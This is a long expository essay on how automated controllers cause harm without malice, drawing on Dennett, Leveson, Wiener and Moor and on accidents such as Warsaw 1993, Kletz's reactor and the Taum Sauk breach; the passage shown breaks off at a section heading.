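# How automated systems without moral understanding cause harm without malice

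## What it means to do harm without malice or understanding

An automated system can injure or kill people without wanting to and without understanding what its inputs mean. It receives a signal and responds in the only way its designers provided for, which turns out to be wrong for the situation. Such accidents happen in factories, aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, and many involve machines far too simple for anyone to call intelligent. They raise the engineering question of what would have stopped the machine, and the philosophical question of whether it lacked facts or something like a conscience.

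In an early case from 1981, a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, pushed a repairman against a machine for milling gearwheels and crushed him to death. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) recounts the death from a newspaper clipping in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, and adds that the repairman had not followed the instructions for shutting down the arm before he entered its workspace. Dennett asks why a Philadelphia newspaper printed the story, since machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answers that this machine was a robot, and readers could imagine that it had a mind and so had committed a murder.

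Murder requires what Anglo-American law calls *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett borrows a dictionary definition that lists three culpable states: a purpose, a belief, or negligence, the last of which it treats as nonmental. The definition doesn't require emotion, so a killer who feels nothing is as guilty as one in a rage. Dennett remarks that the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek* would qualify. This removes the easiest reason for acquitting machines, since no existing machine could be guilty if guilt required hatred or remorse. Dennett does find purposes and beliefs, in the thin sense he has in mind, in many ordinary programs.

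Dennett's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game. He calls it an intentional system because people could predict and explain its moves by treating it as having beliefs about the board and a desire to win. But he does not think it could bear full moral responsibility. Its beliefs and desires were all about chess, which harms no one. It also showed little sign of having beliefs about its own beliefs or desires about its own desires, which Dennett calls higher-order intentionality and considers necessary for moral responsibility. HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, does have such states in the story, so Dennett can seriously ask whether HAL is guilty and consider excuses a human defendant might offer, such as insanity, brainwashing or duress.

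The arm at Akashi needs no excuses. Dennett does not spell out why, but his account makes it fairly plain. Malice is the intention to harm, and an intention to harm has to be about somebody: it takes some representation of a victim and of the injury. Nothing in the story suggests that the arm had either. Negligence does not fit, though for another reason. To be negligent is to omit some care that one could have taken, and the arm had no way of taking care. If there was negligence at Akashi it belonged to people, either to the repairman who skipped the shutdown or to whoever laid out a workspace that a man could enter while the arm had power. (Dennett mentions only the repairman.)

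So the arm was innocent because it represented so little, not because it was a machine. On Dennett's view, a machine with a richer picture of the world and of itself could lose that innocence.

### The control loop

Engineers describe most automatic machinery as a feedback control loop. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a current version in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to equipment. The equipment acts on a physical process, and sensors measure the result and send the measurements back to the controller. The controller uses them to update its process model, which is its picture of the state of the process, and bases its next commands on that model. A human operator's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be just a few variables.

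A household thermostat is a simple example of all this. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. When its sensor reads below 19.5, the thermostat closes a switch and the boiler fires. When the sensor reads above 20.5, the switch opens again. (The gap stops the boiler from repeatedly switching on and off.) The process model here is one number, the air temperature at the sensor. The controller can't take into account whether a window is open, whether anybody is home, or whether the warmth comes from the boiler or a fire in the kitchen, because it doesn't receive that information. This is a narrow response, meaning a reaction, fixed or trained, to a few inputs that ignores everything those inputs leave out. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor in January, the heating will stay off while the rest of the house freezes, even though every component is working properly.

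Boilers usually also have a separate switch that cuts off the burner if the water gets too hot. An automatic shutdown triggered when a measured value crosses a limit is called a trip, and the condition it puts the equipment in (here, burner off) is called the safe state. Trips are attractive because they are simple, and a simple device has few ways of going wrong. But the choice of a safe state depends on an assumption about the surroundings. Turning the burner off is safe for the boiler but may not be safe for a sick person alone in the house during a hard frost, and the switch has no input that could register the difference.

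An assumption of this kind helped to destroy a reactor at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014. In Leveson's account, workers had replaced the catalyst pellets during a short maintenance stop and were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene to restart the unit. Everyone involved believed that the ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because scientists had once shown the catalyst to be inert towards it. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas, which raised the pressure. Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant disposes of waste gas, to keep liquid out. Closing the line also trapped the gas. The warming continued, the pressure climbed too fast for the relief devices,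 and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

The trip correctly closed the line because the liquid level was too high, and the relief valves worked too. Leveson points out that no protective device failed until the vessels burst.

### Harm with no broken part

Traditional safety engineering looks for the component that failed and tries to make such failures rarer or add barriers to contain their effects. Leveson does not reject this approach, but she thinks it misses a growing share of accidents, especially those involving software. Software does not wear out, and it contributes to losses mostly by doing exactly what its developers intended under conditions in the plant or environment that they had described wrongly or had not considered.

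The alternative that Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out is a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It starts from the commands a controller can give and asks how each could lead to a hazard. A command that does so in a particular situation is an unsafe control action, and there are four ways for it to come about. The handbook's running example is the automatic brake of an airliner:

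- The controller does not give a command that safety requires (no braking after touchdown).
- It gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances (braking during a normal takeoff).
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order (braking that starts some seconds after it should).
- It keeps the command up for too long or stops too soon (braking that ends while the aircraft is still rolling fast).

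Leveson and Thomas call this list "provably complete", which is easier to claim because the category of giving a dangerous command is broad enough to include commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Their insistence that an unsafe control action always includes its context is probably more useful than the completeness. Whether braking is safe, for example, depends on the situation. No engineer would design in a command that was dangerous in every situation. A part can therefore meet its specification and still kill someone, because the specification left out the situation in which its command is dangerous.

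An airliner crash at Warsaw in September 1993 shows how an automated system can cause harm without malice or understanding. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in the air, so designers have software block it until there is evidence of a landing. On the Airbus A320, according to lecture slides by Thomas (2018), the software required a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. Lufthansa flight 2904 landed on one side first, in a crosswind on a wet runway, and its wheels hydroplaned, sliding on the water without spinning up. The wheel brakes came on after 4 seconds and the reversers deployed after 9, when the aircraft was already 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end, and two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

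In the handbook's terms, the command to brake was missing when safety required it. The sensors correctly detected that the weight was not on both struts and that the wheels were not turning fast enough. Based on these two conditions, the software's rule wrongly classified the aircraft as still flying.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft, resembles the Warsaw case. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the landing legs. According to Leveson and Thomas, the legs set off false signals in those sensors as they unfolded, and the software cut the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The lander's software applied a sound rule to a false signal, whereas the rule at Warsaw inferred too much from accurate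 signals.

Leveson and Thomas also describe a harmless case from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars off.

### Wiener on speed and purpose

In a lecture in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, argued against the natural reply that people are in charge of all these machines and can switch them off. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), contains two arguments that writers on automation often treat as one.

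Wiener's first point is that human criticism of a machine can come too late to prevent harm. Machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and understanding how a machine does its task may take longer than the task itself. Criticism then arrives after the damage is done. Wiener compares this to a driver whose senses are so slow that the car hits a wall before he brakes. He adds that people need information as well as the power to intervene. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand up, because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. An operator who has a working off switch but cannot tell in time when to use it is in much the same state.

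Wiener supported this with the learning machines of his day. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He took this as evidence against the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. The argument about time does not depend on learning, however. He says the trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

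Wiener also argues that when people use a machine, an agency foreign to them, to achieve a purpose, the results will be bad if the communication between them about that purpose is incomplete. Most of his examples are folk tales about magic that takes words literally. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after his son dies in factory machinery. Wiener's one industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concludes that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

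The harm in these tales comes from pursuing a goal too literally. The agent has some latitude in how to reach the goal, but the goal as stated omits something the person cared about. Greater skill makes the harm worse, as when a more capable broom floods the house sooner. The thermostat next to the lamp fails in a simpler way. It can only switch on or off, and it does the wrong one because its temperature reading does not mean what its designer assumed. Moving the lamp would fix the problem, but restating the goal would not, because the thermostat's purpose is already clear.

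The handbook has a case that fits Wiener's account. During a planned test, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Unlike the lock that stayed shut at Warsaw, this software chose among several means, and the one it chose was very well suited to hitting the target.

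The line between a misstated goal and a misread input is not sharp. Every fixed response reflects some designer's aim, and the bottle factory could be an example of either problem, depending on how much its program can vary. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. People can correct a misstated goal by stating more accurately what they want, but a misread input requires a better reading of the facts. Wiener's argument about time applies to both.

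### Blameless machines and the people near them

Even if a machine like the arm at Akashi is innocent, that settles very little, according to Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) in *Why Machine Ethics?*. They accept that a system that causes harm in ignorance may deserve no more blame than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers may deserve some. But for complex automata, they argue, this kind of blamelessness gives "insufficient protection" to the people who might get hurt. To keep harm to a minimum, an autonomous system must be aware of the harm its actions might cause and choose them accordingly.

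A toaster presumably needs no moral understanding because its designers can list in advance nearly everything that might go wrong with it, and deal with each problem with a fuse or a better plug. Allen and colleagues argue that designers cannot do this for larger systems. Hundreds of engineers in different companies work on separate components, and there may be no person or group who fully understands how the assembled machine will respond to new inputs. Allen and colleagues' main example is the driverless train, which was already common at airports when they wrote. They call such trains "ethically oblivious". If one ran out of control towards five workers on one track, with a child on the other, nothing in its programming would distinguish between hitting the workers and hitting the child.

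The premise seems right, and Warsaw and Moerdijk both illustrate it. The conclusion is weaker than it looks. If designers cannot foresee every situation, then something has to cope with the unforeseen ones, but it need not be the machine. Allen and colleagues concede as much when they write that, should there prove to be clear limits to building moral machines, people ought to rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more themselves. (Wiener's argument about time then returns as a difficulty for that plan.)

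Their requirement also combines two demands, and a system can meet one without the other. Being cognizant of consequences requires getting facts right, while selecting actions accordingly requires treating some consequences as bad. The software at Warsaw lacked only a fact. Its designers had already decided that passengers should not die, and had built the lock for that reason.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

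*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor, sorts machines by the role ethics plays in them. The weakest category, the ethical impact agent, covers anything whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intends it. One example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, through what Moor calls "designed reflexes". His examples are the device that warns pilots when they are near the ground and the cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent would identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, apply general principles to it and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor considered such machines futuristic when he wrote. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and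 free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

*The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006), an earlier statement of the scheme, lists autopilots among the implicit ethical agents. Plant controllers fall into the two lower categories. A controller that only keeps a tank at a set level is an ethical impact agent, since people downstream may benefit from its operation or drown because of it. If it also has a safety cutoff that stops the pump before the tank overflows, it is an implicit ethical agent. The arm at Akashi, as Dennett describes it, was an ethical impact agent. A gate switch that cut its power whenever somebody walked in would have made it an implicit ethical agent.

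The lock on the reversers at Warsaw was also an implicit ethical agent, which is awkward for Moor's scheme because the safety feature that engineers had built in to protect lives kept the aircraft from stopping. Moor does allow for implicit *unethical* agents, but his example is a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam, so its harmful function is built in. A better match is what he calls the Goodman agent, a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It gives correct results until the end of 1999. From 2000 on, it treats new dates as older than those of the late twentieth century, although the program has not changed, because the new dates fall outside the range in which the shortcut works.

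Moor, who defended ethical robots, thought that engineers should aim higher than implicit agents. He did not think this required consciousness or free will, since chess programs play well without either. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. The objection he took most seriously was the factual one that computers lacked common-sense knowledge, on which ethics so often depends.

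### A test for each case

One way to work out what was missing in an accident of this sort is to imagine adding things to the machine one at a time and ask at which point the harm would no longer have happened. None of the writers above proposes this test, which is this report's own.

Giving the controller correct measurements of the quantities it acts on, without changing its rule, would have prevented the failures of the Mars Polar Lander and the thermostat beside the lamp, but it would have made no difference to Flight 2904.

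Suppose the controller had factual understanding, meaning a correct grasp of what is happening and what an action will cause, but kept the purposes its designers gave it. That would have been enough at Warsaw, where the controller needed to know only that the aircraft was on the ground. Moerdijk would have required far more, because the protection system would have had to recognize that gas was forming through a reaction nobody at the plant believed possible, and that closing the line would trap it. The operators and designers did not understand this either, so it would be odd to fault the machine in particular for lacking that understanding.

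Moral understanding means grasping that what is happening matters to someone and is a reason to act or stop. It makes the difference when a system has the facts right but its goals lead it to continue anyway, or when every option would hurt someone, as with the runaway train.

Moral understanding cannot replace factual understanding. A pilot's assistant that cared deeply about the passengers but believed the aircraft was still in the air would have kept the reversers locked to protect them. Factual understanding stops a machine only when it bears on a purpose the machine was set up to serve. A controller that correctly detected a man in the path of the arm at Akashi would have kept the arm moving unless someone had set it up to treat men differently from crates. The test therefore treats factual understanding as sufficient when the designers or operators already had a purpose that called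 for stopping the machine in response to the fact. At Akashi they did, since the instructions told workers to shut down the arm before going in. Cutting the power when a person was detected in the workspace would probably have saved him, and the arm would not have needed a conscience to do it. This is uncertain because Dennett does not say what had malfunctioned, and a fault in the drive or the brake might have defeated any stop command.

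## A chemical reactor whose computer held every control still

Cutting the power to a robot arm makes it safe because it stops moving. A chemical reactor is harder to make safe because its contents keep reacting and giving off heat even when nobody touches the valves, so a controller that does nothing can still let an accident happen.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, reported an accident of this kind at another company, which he does not name, in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981), an issue of the safety newsletter he wrote. A computer ran the reactor in batches, filling it, letting the contents react and emptying it before starting again. A reflux condenser removed heat from the vessel. Vapour boiling off the contents met water-cooled surfaces, turned back to liquid and ran down into the reactor. Increasing the flow of cooling water removed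 more heat.

The programmers had told the computer to respond to any fault on the plant by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. One day, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, so the water stayed at its low initial flow while the reaction got going. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal and the signal false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and discharged the reactor's contents to the atmosphere. Kletz does not mention any injuries.

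In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the computer's unsafe control action was failing to give the rest of the command to increase the cooling. Nobody had instructed it to leave the condenser short of water. The shortage resulted from a general rule about faults and the chance timing of one fault signal.

### Whether anything had failed

Leveson has long used this accident as an example of harm without a broken part. Her lecture slides, *Software System Safety* (2004), include a diagram of the reactor under the heading "Accident with No Component Failures". In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she argues that the components, including the software, worked as specified and that greater reliability would not have prevented the accident.

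This doesn't fit Kletz's account. Leveson defines a failure as the inability of a component to perform its intended function. By that definition, a sensor that reports low oil in a properly filled gearbox has failed, or, if the fault was in the wiring, the wiring has failed. A more reliable oil signal would have prevented the accident that day.

Leveson's larger argument still holds after this correction, because the computer's rule applied to every fault. The computer would also have held the cooling water flow where it was if the gearbox really had been short of oil, or if a fault signal had come from elsewhere on the plant. Replacing the oil sensor would have removed only one trigger. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson describes an F-16 whose software had the same kind of flaw. When a test pilot on the runway gave the command to raise the landing gear,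 the computer raised it and damaged the aircraft. The software should have first checked whether there was weight on the wheels. Raising the gear is a good response to that command in the air, just as holding the controls still is a good response to a fault in some states of a chemical plant.

Kletz also distinguished faulty equipment from faulty analysis. At one of ICI's own plants, a microprocessor was supposed to switch off all its output signals if the power failed for more than 20 seconds. Instead it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. He classed this as a hardware fault because the equipment did not do what its designers intended. But he suspected that the most serious hazards came from faulty analysis, when people treat a computer as a "black box" and assume it will do what they want without finding out how it works.

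A correct measurement would therefore have prevented this discharge, but only by luck, because it would have left the fault rule in place. A little factual understanding would have been a more reliable protection. The computer had begun to increase the cooling water, so its program had reached the step at which the reaction needed more cooling. A fault rule that took account of that step would have been enough, without a new sensor. Moral understanding would have added nothing, since the designers already wanted to keep the reactor from overheating and had programmed the increase in cooling to prevent it.

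### How holding still goes wrong

Holding every control still is a reasonable response when a process is steady. If material flows in and out at a constant rate and the temperature isn't changing, the settings of a minute ago are probably right for the next few minutes too. If one instrument starts giving strange readings, freezing the controls keeps the computer from acting on them and gives people time to look. The rule in Kletz's reactor depends on the present settings being right, but during a batch the right settings change, and they may change quickly for a short while after the catalyst goes in.

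Kletz gives no figures, so the following example is purely illustrative. Suppose that the contents of a reactor need 10 MJ of heat to warm by one degree, that they start at 80 °C, and that the relief valve opens at 120 °C. The reaction generates 500 kW and the condenser, frozen at a low water flow, removes 100 kW. The temperature then rises at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{G - R}{C}$$

where $G$ is the heat generated, $R$ the heat removed and $C$ the heat needed per degree. The surplus is 400 kW, so the contents warm by 0.04 °C a second, or 2.4 °C a minute. Warming them by 40 °C takes 400 MJ, which at 400 kW takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

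That is too optimistic, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. Suppose instead that heat generation doubles with every 10 °C, so that $G = 500 \cdot 2^{(T-80)/10}$ kW, while the frozen condenser still removes 100 kW. Writing $x$ for the number of ten-degree steps above 80 °C, the time to reach 120 °C is

$$t = 1000 \int_0^4 \frac{dx}{5 \cdot 2^x - 1} = 1000 \, \log_2 \frac{79}{64} \approx 304 \text{ seconds}$$

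or about 5 minutes. The rise is very uneven. The first ten degrees take 170 seconds and the last ten take 18, and by 120 °C the reaction is generating 8,000 kW.

The time in which somebody can still rescue the batch is shorter than 5 minutes. Suppose the condenser could remove 1,000 kW with its water fully on. The reaction generates that much at 90 °C, which it reaches after 170 seconds. An operator who restores full cooling within two minutes will bring the temperature down again. One who does it after four minutes is too late, because the contents are then close to 100 °C and generating nearly twice what the condenser can remove. (The model leaves out some things that would help, such as the reactants running out and the condenser removing more heat from hotter contents, so it exaggerates the speed somewhat.)

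The same model shows why holding the controls still works in a steady process. If the contents generate 100 kW at 80 °C and the condenser removes 100 kW, the temperature stays constant. If a disturbance warms the contents by one degree, the excess takes about a quarter of an hour to grow to two degrees, which is plenty of time for someone to walk to a gearbox and check the oil.

The second half of the rule, the alarm, brought people in as intended but directed them to the gearbox. Nothing in Kletz's account suggests that they knew the cooling water had stopped increasing. The misleading alarm made Wiener's difficulty about time worse. Kletz describes another plant where a power failure caused the computer to print a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately trip the plant, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do. Kletz did not blame him,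 because people with too much information may well do nothing, and are unlikely to reason that if they are confused, they should assume the worst and shut down.

### Cooling and stopping can be wrong too

Replacing "hold everything" with "cool the reactor" would probably have saved Kletz's batch, but it is flawed as a general rule for reactors. *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a bulletin for plant workers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a 1996 explosion at a British dye factory that illustrates the flaw.

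The reactor held about 2.3 cubic metres. Over some 5 hours, workers fed nitrosylsulfuric acid into a mixture of an amine and sulfuric acid, keeping the temperature between 30 and 40 °C. The reaction gave off heat. The factory had run the process for years and made hundreds of batches without trouble. This time, the batch overheated to almost 50 °C early in the feed, and the workers stopped adding acid. They then cooled the batch to 25 °C, below the permitted range, and resumed the feed at that temperature. Once all the acid was in, the cooling could no longer control the temperature, which rose past the highest value the instrument could record. The reactor exploded. Its lower part landed on the floor of the building, its agitator on the roof, and its top about 150 metres away. Nobody was hurt, but the direct cost exceeded £2 million.

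Cooling made the batch more dangerous because it slowed the reaction while the acid kept coming in. If the doubling rule from the earlier example applied here, the reaction at 25 °C would have run half as fast as at 35 °C. Unreacted acid builds up in the vessel as stored energy, and it can react all at once when the temperature rises again. AIChE reports an estimate that about 30% of the acid had accumulated this way.

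The overcooling may not have been enough by itself to blow up the reactor. Laboratory studies and computer simulations indicated that the runaway might have needed another source of heat, such as steam leaking into the reactor's jacket. The overcooling left the batch with less margin against any other heat that reached it.

People controlled this feed by hand, but an automatic controller could do exactly what the workers did: stop the feed above 40 °C, start cooling, and resume feeding once the temperature is no longer too high. Its readings would be accurate throughout, but its rule would treat a low temperature as safe.

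Cooling can also come too late. *Polymerisation runaway reaction, May 1992*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a batch that gave off more heat than expected after the first charge of catalyst. The plant put the batch on full cooling, but the reaction still ran away.

Stopping the machinery is no more reliable. According to another AIChE bulletin, *What If Your Agitator Fails?*, when a reactor's stirrer stops, the reaction slows or stops and unreacted chemicals accumulate. If someone then restarts the stirrer, those chemicals may react faster than the cooling system can handle. Kletz does not say what his gearbox drove. If it drove the stirrer, a computer that shut the gearbox down to keep it from running dry would have risked this kind of accident. Outside chemistry, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise injured someone by carrying out its standard fallback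 of pulling over.

### What a HAZOP study could have found

Before building a plant, chemical engineers usually look for such problems with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A small team goes through the drawing of the pipes and instruments, one pipe at a time. For each pipe, the team combines a property, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "less", "more", "reverse", "early" and "late". For "less" and "flow", the team asks what could cause less flow in the pipe, what would happen next and whether the plant could cope.

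In Kletz's condenser, "less flow" of cooling water just after the catalyst has gone in leads directly to overheating. A study of this type had been done at the plant, but it missed the problem. Kletz explains that those concerned did not understand what went on inside the computer. Someone looking at a drawing for causes of low water flow will think of a stopped pump or a stuck valve. They are unlikely to think of the oil in a gearbox, because no pipe ran from the gearbox to the condenser and the two were connected only in the program.

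Kletz recommended asking the same questions about the computer. For every deviation, including the loss of a signal, the team should ask exactly what the computer will do and what the consequences will be. If the consequences are hazardous, the team should consider different instructions or an independent backup. He objected to giving computers or people blanket instructions of the form "when a fault develops, do this", and recommended considering every fault separately for every mode of operation.

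A few years later, A. J. Margetts turned this into a procedure in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers* (1987). A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that switches equipment such as valves and pumps. Margetts recommends a second study, of the control program's flow chart, by a group that includes the engineer who specified the logic. As well as using the guide words, the group asks whether a control action could take the process outside its design range, and what happens if an input reads zero, reads full scale, drifts or is wrong. Asking the last question about the oil signal at the step where cooling increases would have exposed the fault in Kletz's reactor.

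Margetts also describes a case in which the method revealed an omission. A reactor's program repeatedly checked three instruments and four valves, but when the group applied the guide words to temperature, they found that the program didn't check its rate of change. A rapid rise gives warning while the temperature itself is still within limits. In the illustrative reactor above, the contents are at only 85 °C after about a minute and a half, but they are already warming by more than 3 °C a minute. Margetts proposed adding software to calculate the rate and trip the reactor if it was too high.

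Nearly three decades later, the operators at Moerdijk did not have this information. Leveson notes that nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising, which is hard to judge by eye from changing readings. They believed the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added more heat.

Guide words produce questions, but people have to know or imagine the answers. A team that shared the mistaken belief about the catalyst at Moerdijk could have considered "more temperature" in the reactor and still concluded that nothing much would happen. The number of questions is also a problem. A plant with 40 possible fault signals and 8 batch stages (again, invented figures) has 320 combinations of one fault with one stage, and 6,240 combinations of two simultaneous faults with one stage. Testing doesn't solve this problem, since Margetts considered it very hard, if not impossible, to test every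 combination of inputs and outputs at every step of a program.

Leveson thinks HAZOP has a more specific weakness, in the same area where Kletz found it. She cites a comparison at a fertilizer plant, where a highly experienced team's HAZOP produced 436 actions but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when one of the reactors tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that didn't know about the fire then applied STPA, which starts from the commands a controller can give, and found the problem with less than half the people and time.

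This is decent evidence that a good HAZOP can overlook unsafe logic in automation, but weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. Leveson helped develop STPA, and the comparison covers only one plant, where HAZOP was already known to have missed a flaw that led to a fire. A fair comparison would also need to include plants where STPA was used first and missed something. For the reactor, the choice of method probably mattered less than whether anyone doing the analysis could say what the program would do.

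### Making the safe state depend on the stage

If holding, cooling and stopping can each be dangerous, a batch process has no single safe state. Margetts therefore makes the emergency response depend on the stage of the batch. If something fails while the reactor is being charged or emptied, the sequence is abandoned and the valves are set to their safe positions. During the reaction, the controller monitors temperature, pressure and level, and an alarm calls the operator if one of them leaves its normal range. If it also passes the safe limit, the reaction has to be stopped.

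In his example the controller does this by opening a valve in the base of the reactor, so that the contents run into a tank of cold water. It also opens the cooling valves, closes the inlets and checks that the vessel is emptying. A bursting disc, which gives way at a set pressure, is the backup if these measures fail. Dumping the batch would be an absurdly drastic response to a doubtful oil signal. A sensible rule for Kletz's reactor would have been much milder. Before the catalyst went in, the computer could have held every control still and waited for the operators. Afterwards it should have sounded the same alarm and kept increasing the cooling water.

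Logic of this kind gives up the simplicity of a single rule for all faults. It also adds the stage to the controller's process model, which can be wrong about it. At the dye factory, a program that recorded only "feeding acid" would have had the stage right but missed the danger, which depended on how much acid had not yet reacted. A thermometer can't measure that amount, but a controller could estimate it by comparing the heat released so far with the heat that the acid already added should have produced. Alternatively, designers could keep the acid from accumulating. HSE's *Control systems* lists, among the functions of such systems, preventing automatic or manual actions that might start a hazard. For example, a lock that kept the feed valve shut below 30 °C would have stopped the workers from resuming the feed at 25 °C. It would not have needed an estimate of what was in the vessel.

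Engineers can also provide protection that doesn't depend on the main controls. *An Emergency Condensing System for a Large Propylene Oxide Polymerisation Reactor* describes a second condenser that Kneale and Forster designed to contain a runaway if the primary cooling failed. They could not size it for one set of conditions because the conditions changed throughout the batch, so they built a model of the reaction from plant data and used it to calculate how a runaway would behave at higher temperatures.

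## The Taum Sauk reservoir, pumped full until its wall failed

Unlike the false signal in Kletz's reactor, which concerned the oil in a gearbox, the false reading at the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri was of the water level, on which the whole operation depended.

Taum Sauk stores energy by using spare grid power at night to pump water from a lower reservoir to an upper one on the levelled top of Proffit Mountain. During the day the water runs back down through the same two reversible pumps and generates power. In 2005 the upper reservoir covered 55 acres and held about 4,350 acre-feet, or 5.4 million cubic metres. It was enclosed by a two-kilometre bank of dumped rock with a ten-foot concrete wall on top. No river ran into it, so the designers left out a spillway, the channel through which most dams release surplus water, and relied on automatic controls to stop the pumps. Operators ran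 the plant remotely from another dam, on instructions from a control centre in St Louis.

On 14 December 2005 the pumping went on too long. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such projects, investigated the failure. According to its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), water began to run over the lowest part of the wall at about 4:55 a.m. It fell ten feet onto the bank and dug away the rock at the foot of the wall. The last pump stopped at about 5:15. At almost the same moment one section of wall fell, then probably a second, and the bank behind them washed out. The flow peaked at 273,000 cubic feet a second, nine times the figure in the plant's emergency plan. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes through a gap 656 feet wide.

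The water ran down the mountain into Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park, where it destroyed the house of the park superintendent, Jerry Toops, and pushed his family upstream across a highway into a field. It also swept away a tractor-trailer and a car. Rescuers reached the family and the drivers after the flood receded, and nobody died. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reported three injured children among the five people in the house, while Courthouse News reported that the whole family was injured. The plant superintendent did not learn of the breach until about six o'clock. He called Toops, who was on the plant's emergency call list, but nobody answered.

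### A sensor four feet too high

The level sensors lay deep in the reservoir, inside a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope. They measured pressure, which gives the depth of water above the sensor. The controller calculated the surface level by adding that depth to the sensor's installed elevation, 1,500 feet above sea level, so the result was correct only if the sensor had not moved.

In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane to stop leaks. Bolts through the membrane would have made new leaks, so the installers tied the instrument pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. The fasteners later failed and the pipes bowed sideways, pulling their lower ends, and the sensors inside, up the slope. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), three outside consultants appointed by FERC, suggest in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* that the rush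 of water from the pumps bent the pipes.

By the morning of the accident the sensors were about four feet too high. With the surface at 1,597.7 feet and a sensor at 1,504, there are 93.7 feet of water above the sensor, and the controller arrives at a level of 1,593.7. That was the reading when the last pump stopped. The levels that mattered, in feet above sea level, were these:

| Elevation | What it refers to |
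|---|---|
| 1,594.0 | Reading at which the last pump would stop automatically |
| 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | Emergency probes as first installed |
| 1,597.0 | Lowest point of the wall |
| 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 | Emergency probes as found after the accident |
| 1,597.7 | Highest true water level, approximately |
| 1,598.0 | True level at which the last pump would have stopped automatically |

The main control's limit of 1,594 feet was three feet below the lowest point of the wall, which left room for an error of up to three feet. If its reading had been four feet too low, it would have stopped the pump when the water was a foot above that point.

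Hendron and colleagues report that an operator shut the pump down by hand at a reading of 1,593.7, before the controller could do so automatically. The operator was following instructions from St Louis to stop just short of the automatic limit, and was relying on the same false reading as the controller.

The top of the wall, at 1,599 feet when new, had also sunk by one to two feet as the rock underneath settled. The old level gauge was fixed to the wall and sank with it by about a foot, so AmerenUE believes the water was really at 1,595 feet when the gauge read 1,596. The instruments installed in 2004 gave the true elevation, at least at first. The plant kept filling the reservoir to a reading of 1,596, so the water was now a foot higher, and the margin at the wall's lowest point fell from two feet to one. The old gauge had given the wrong elevation but roughly the right distance to the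 top of the wall, which determined the risk of overflow.

### A backup above the top of the wall

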